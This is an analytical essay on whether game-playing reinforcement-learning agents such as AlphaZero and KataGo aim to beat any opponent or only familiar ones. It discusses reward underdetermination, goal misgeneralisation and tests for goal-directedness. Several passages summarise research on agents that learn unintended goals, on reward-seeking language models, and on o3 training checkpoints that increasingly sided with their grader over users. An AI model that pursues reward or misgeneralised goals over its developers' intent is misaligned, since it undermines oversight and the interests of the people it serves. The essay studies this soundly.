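Dennett would not sharply distinguish having an aim from having the right responses. In a later example, a designer said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful, although no line of its code contained such a rule. On this view, attributing an aim is justified if it predicts behaviour well, and even an endgame table can be said to have one. On a stricter view, an agent has an aim only if something inside it compares outcomes and chooses between them. The two views agree about most games, but researchers would look at how the agent plays in new positions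 under the first view and at what its network computes under the second.

### Why reward alone cannot choose

An agent trained on some reward could have a different goal, even if reinforcement learning's reward hypothesis is true. The hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising a reward signal, which only means that we could write any goal as a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

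The argument that reward cannot settle the matter has two premises:

1. If two descriptions call for the same moves in every training game, agents that fit them earn the same reward in training.
2. Training selects between agents only by the reward they earn.

Training therefore cannot select between descriptions of an agent's aim that agree on every training game. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

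The same problem arises for language models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking models plausible should also take seriously a family of similar motivations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motivations even less than it determines its actions.

The first premise is hard to deny, but descriptions rarely agree on every game. Suppose a risky move is available in one game in 100, and a training opponent refutes it once in 1,000 tries. An agent that always plays it would lose one extra game in 100,000, or about 290 over the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. Training would penalise the move, but so weakly that other influences could easily matter more.

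The second premise is false as it stands. AlphaZero's training also pushed its network to imitate its search and penalized large weights, while AlphaStar's penalized departures from human play. Also, because training adjusts weights, two networks that choose identical moves but compute them differently can change in different ways after the same game.

What survives is a weaker conclusion. If reward doesn't distinguish between two aims, something else must, such as the network's structure, its starting weights, the other terms in the objective or the order of the games. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to Bayesian updating, where the final probability of a hypothesis depends on its prior as well as the evidence. In that spirit,

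final odds of aim U over aim F = initial odds × (selection for U / selection for F)

If reward selects equally for both, the ratio is 1 and the initial odds decide.

Reward can even spread a trait that contributes nothing to winning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this in language models with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection. In its simplest form,

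change in the average of trait z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

where w is how strongly selection favours each case and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when cases with more of the trait also do better. Suppose half of an agent's games contain a certain habit, and the agent wins 60% of those games and 50% of the others. If selection is proportional to wins, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 and the average of w is 0.55. The habit's share therefore rises by about 0.045, from 50% to 54.5%. A useless habit that always accompanies the first one spreads just as fast. If two aims win equally often, the covariance is zero, and selection by reward favours neither.

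### Failures of aim and failures of skill

Some agents in experiments have learned a goal other than the one their designers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

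*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes an agent trained on game levels with a coin at the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

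Another player can cause the same confusion. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and collected penalties. It had learned to follow the other player, which had always worked in training.

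Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that far more capable systems could similarly learn goals that conflict with human interests and that carry over to situations outside training.

KataGo's defeats look different from the failure of the coin agent, which competently pursued another goal. KataGo achieves no other goal by letting its ring die. It estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, as we would expect from a player who badly wanted to win but misjudged the position.

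KataGo's training after the attack also suggests that it lost for lack of skill. David Wu reported that after two months of practice from ring positions, the network judged many of them very differently, although the reward for winning had stayed the same. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the problem as a failure to learn a concept. Beginners learn what makes a group alive or dead, but KataGo seems to have learned only an approximation that was good enough for its training games.

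However, the network's estimate of its winning chances is trained on games against itself. If a copy of KataGo wouldn't attack the ring either, then 99% could be an accurate forecast for KataGo's usual opponent. A researcher could test this by letting a copy take over the adversary's stones in the middle of an attack. If the copy completes the capture, the forecast was wrong even for games between copies. If it plays elsewhere and loses, the forecast was right for familiar opponents, and the original defeat is as consistent with an aim to beat only those opponents as with an aim to beat anyone, pursued with poor judgement. The result probably depends on the stage of the attack. A copy should manage to capture a ring when that takes only one move, but it might well ignore a ring with several liberties left.

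### Whether simplicity favours the universal aim

If several aims fit the reward, training may settle on the simplest. "Win" is a simpler aim than "win against players resembling my own versions from the last few weeks". AlphaZero's network receives no input identifying its opponent, so the more complicated aim would have to refer to something the network never observes.

There is some evidence that training starts with simple policies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory that predicts training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Regret is the difference between the reward of the best possible policy and that of the current one. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of the network's complexity rose in steps.

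But a simple aim may require a very complicated policy. An agent that wins against anyone needs a good answer to every move an opponent might make. On the stagewise picture, training makes the policy more complex when that reduces regret, and learning to answer an attack that no training opponent makes doesn't reduce regret. This fits Wu's explanation that KataGo has its weakness because large rings are too rare to make a better way of counting liberties worth learning.

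Simplicity therefore supports the aim of winning against anyone only if the network represents its aim separately from its knowledge of how to achieve it. Such a network could combine a simple goal with crude methods. If the network has only a policy and no separate goal, the simplest policy that beats the training opponents is likely to have gaps wherever those opponents never tested it.

### Whether varied opponents favour the universal aim

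More varied training can reveal differences between descriptions of an agent's objective that previously agreed. In the coin experiment, placing the coin at random in even a few percent of training levels meant that running to the right no longer earned the full reward, and the agent became much less likely to miss the coin.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Its example is reward seeking, which could help a language model on almost any task.

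*Physics of RL* shows how this could happen in a toy model. On each attempt, a model either reasons about what will earn reward or uses a method specific to that environment. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement transfers to other environments. Suppose an agent plays a million games, split evenly among its opponents. With 10 opponents, it has 100,000 games to learn a special response to each one, but with 1,000 opponents it has only 1,000. A method that works against every opponent can improve over all million games in both cases.

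In the model, reasoning about reward can therefore win out over the specific methods even if it is rare at first, provided training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more environments training must include, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The result assumes that this reasoning gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific methods. The model also assumes that getting better at one approach never helps with the other, which the essay calls unrealistic. One reader objected that a general skill needn't involve thinking about reward, since arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere.

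Much of this also applies to games. Each frozen opponent is a separate problem for the learner, so adding opponents is one way to add environments. AlphaStar's league ended with almost 900 opponents. Because skills that are useful against many opponents have an advantage, training should be more likely to produce a general method of play than a long list of responses to particular opponents.

The prediction about seeking reward applies less well to game-playing agents such as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network receives only the board as input, so it has no information about its training, whereas a language model can read about how people grade it.

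An agent that uses a general method may also not aim to beat everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, training against a varied pool favours a player that works out whom it is facing and adapts. That player uses one method throughout, but it can lose every round to a kind of opponent it has never met, as an earlier section showed. It clearly aims to beat only familiar kinds of opponent. But in chess and Go, perfect play is a general method that works against anyone, so training against a varied pool could push an agent towards it.

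Training against varied opponents pushes an agent toward winning against anyone, but only within the range of play those opponents cover. AlphaStar's 900 players all descended from networks that imitated human games, and they all trained in the same league. The larger pools that Czempin and Gleave tested also did not remove their agents' weaknesses.

Opponents in self-play also change over time, which may itself affect what an agent learns. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three results of training under shifting conditions. An agent may become a generalist, learn to behave differently in different conditions, or keep replacing one strategy with another. Agents in the disc game kept replacing their strategies endlessly, and the adaptive rock-paper-scissors players learned to behave differently against different opponents. Neither result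 is evidence that the agents aim to win against anyone they might face.

### A position that would decide

The best test is a position in which the descriptions imply different moves. Suppose an agent can choose between two moves. Move A wins against any defence but needs 40 more accurate moves. Move B wins in five moves unless the opponent plays one particular reply, R, after which the agent loses. None of the agent's training opponents ever plays R.

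If the agent never makes a mistake, both moves win every training game and earn +1. The trap cannot earn more than a certain win, so the reward for winning does not favour either move. Two things could break the tie in favour of B:

- With discounting at 0.99 per move, the slow win counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, and the fast one for 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.
- If the agent goes wrong in 5% of its long wins and then loses, A earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while B still earns 1.

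AlphaZero and AlphaStar don't discount the result of a game, so only the agent's own mistakes can make the trap more rewarding for them. If a share r of opponents would play R, B earns 1 − 2r on average. In the second case, B is better than A when r is below 5%.

An agent with the universal aim plays A, provided that "any opponent" includes one who knows R. An agent with the familiar aim plays B. An agent that relies on learned responses will probably also play B, because similar traps have worked before. To tell the last two agents apart, we need another position where the trap looks the same but a small change elsewhere on the board lets the usual opponents refute it with their normal reply.

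| Position | Universal aim | Familiar aim | Learned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trap fails only to R, which the usual opponents never play** | A | B | B |
| **Similar-looking trap that the usual opponents would refute** | A | A | B |

Choosing B in the first position doesn't establish the familiar aim, because the agent may have missed R. A tester can check by playing B for the agent and then having it play the opponent's side. If it plays R, it can find the refutation. If it doesn't, its choice of B may reflect a lack of skill and is weak evidence of its aim.

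This check exposes a difficulty with pure self-play. If an agent can find R, so can the copy it plays against, so the copy will refute the trap in training and the agent will learn to avoid it. In a game of perfect information, the universal and familiar aims should therefore differ mainly where the agent can't find the refutation, and there its mistake looks like a lack of skill. The aims could still differ if the network finds R when defending but doesn't predict it when attacking, since these are separate positions and nothing forces its evaluations of them to agree.

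The test is easier to apply to agents trained against opponents other than themselves. The adversary trained against KataGo, for example, plays for a capture that a competent amateur would prevent. Hidden information also makes the aims distinguishable, even in pure self-play. An agent that has learned that scissors beats paper may still keep playing paper if its opponents nearly always play rock.

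Researchers can create cases that distinguish between a language model's possible aims by changing what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

Most game-playing networks receive no description of their expected opponents, but the Goofspiel network that Liu, Lanctot and colleagues trained does. A tester could give it the same position with two different descriptions. If it switches from A to B when told that nobody will play R, its aim depends on the expected opponents, as its designers intended.

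### The network without search

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar choose their actions without searching ahead, and KataGo's network can also play without search. Programs playing this way don't explicitly compare possible futures, so it is natural to start by describing their play as learned responses.

There is good evidence that at least one chess network does more than match patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and gave the network puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve. Then they replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with activity from an altered version of the puzzle.

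Changing the network's activity at the square where a piece would land two turns later greatly reduced the probability of the correct first move. The effect should have been small if the network evaluated only the immediate move. A simple model given the network's internal activity could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network identified a single best line. Diogo Cruz (2025) extended the work and found signs that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and evaluates more than one line of play.

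This is evidence against a plain look-up table, at least for that network. It doesn't show whose replies the network predicts, because in a puzzle with one best line, the strongest reply is usually also the one a copy of the program would play. Testing this would require positions like the one with the trap, where the best defence and the usual defence differ.

Networks seem to plan without a search program outside chess too. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained networks with memory to find food in a simulated world where they had no opponents to beat. The agents remembered food patches and showed signs of planning their movements, which the researchers detected with methods from neuroscience.

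MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take an approach closer to Dennett's. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For a single choice among k options, the measure comes down to

G(U) = max E[log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/k)], where p(a) is proportional to e^(β · U(a))

Here U(a) measures how well action a serves the proposed goal, and E is the average over the actions the agent takes. The number β sets how reliably the imagined goal-seeker picks the best action, and the maximum is over β. The baseline is the prediction that all k actions are equally likely.

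Suppose an agent plays A over B in 90% of the positions where both are available, and A is always the better move for winning against anyone. The best prediction gives A a probability of 90%, and G is about 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1 bit for two options. If A is also always the better move against the usual opponents, G is the same for the aim of winning against them, so the underdetermination argument applies to this measure too.

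The familiar and universal aims score differently in positions with a trap. If the agent plays B 90% of the time in such a position, the familiar aim still scores 0.53 bits. The universal aim scores 0 if β can't be negative, because its best prediction is that both moves are equally likely. G measures behaviour, so it can't detect whether anything inside the agent compares outcomes. For example, an endgame table that always picks the only winning move when there is one would get the highest possible score.

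### The network with search

Adding search changes the answer, because the search compares future positions by who is likely to win. If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result. Otherwise, the network estimates it. We may still be able to describe the network as a set of learned responses, but not the whole program. Its designers wrote the search to pursue winning, so we don't need to infer that aim from the moves.

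But winning against whom? AlphaZero's search uses the same network for both sides, so it expects the opponent to consider the replies that it would consider itself. Suppose the search is examining the trap, and the network gives R a probability of 0.001. Take c as 1 in the selection rule described earlier, and let untried replies start with the same evaluation as the usual reply. R then gets its first try when

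0.001 · √N > 0.999 · √N / (1 + N)

where N is the number of simulations that have continued past the trap. This happens at about 1,000 simulations. At a probability of 0.0001, it would take about 10,000. Programs give untried moves different starting values, so the exact numbers vary, but an opponent's unlikely replies generally have to wait longer.

Once the search has tried R, the network evaluates the resulting position. If it correctly rates the position as losing for the agent, the search explores R more often and soon rejects the move that leads into the trap. If it still rates the position as winning for the agent, the search does not favor R over the usual reply and may stop exploring it before the refutation becomes clear. More simulations therefore help a great deal when the network overlooks a reply, but less when it misjudges the resulting position, as KataGo misjudged the rings.

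With few simulations, a program of this kind mostly aims to beat an opponent that resembles itself. With unlimited simulations, its evaluations approach those of perfect play, and its aim becomes to win against any opponent. In practice, programs use a number between these extremes, and the same network can choose the trap at 100 simulations and reject it at 10,000.

A program's search can model an opponent other than a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary whose search used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's replies. A designer could change KataGo's search in the same way, using another program's network. KataGo would then choose moves to beat that program, with no further training of its own network.
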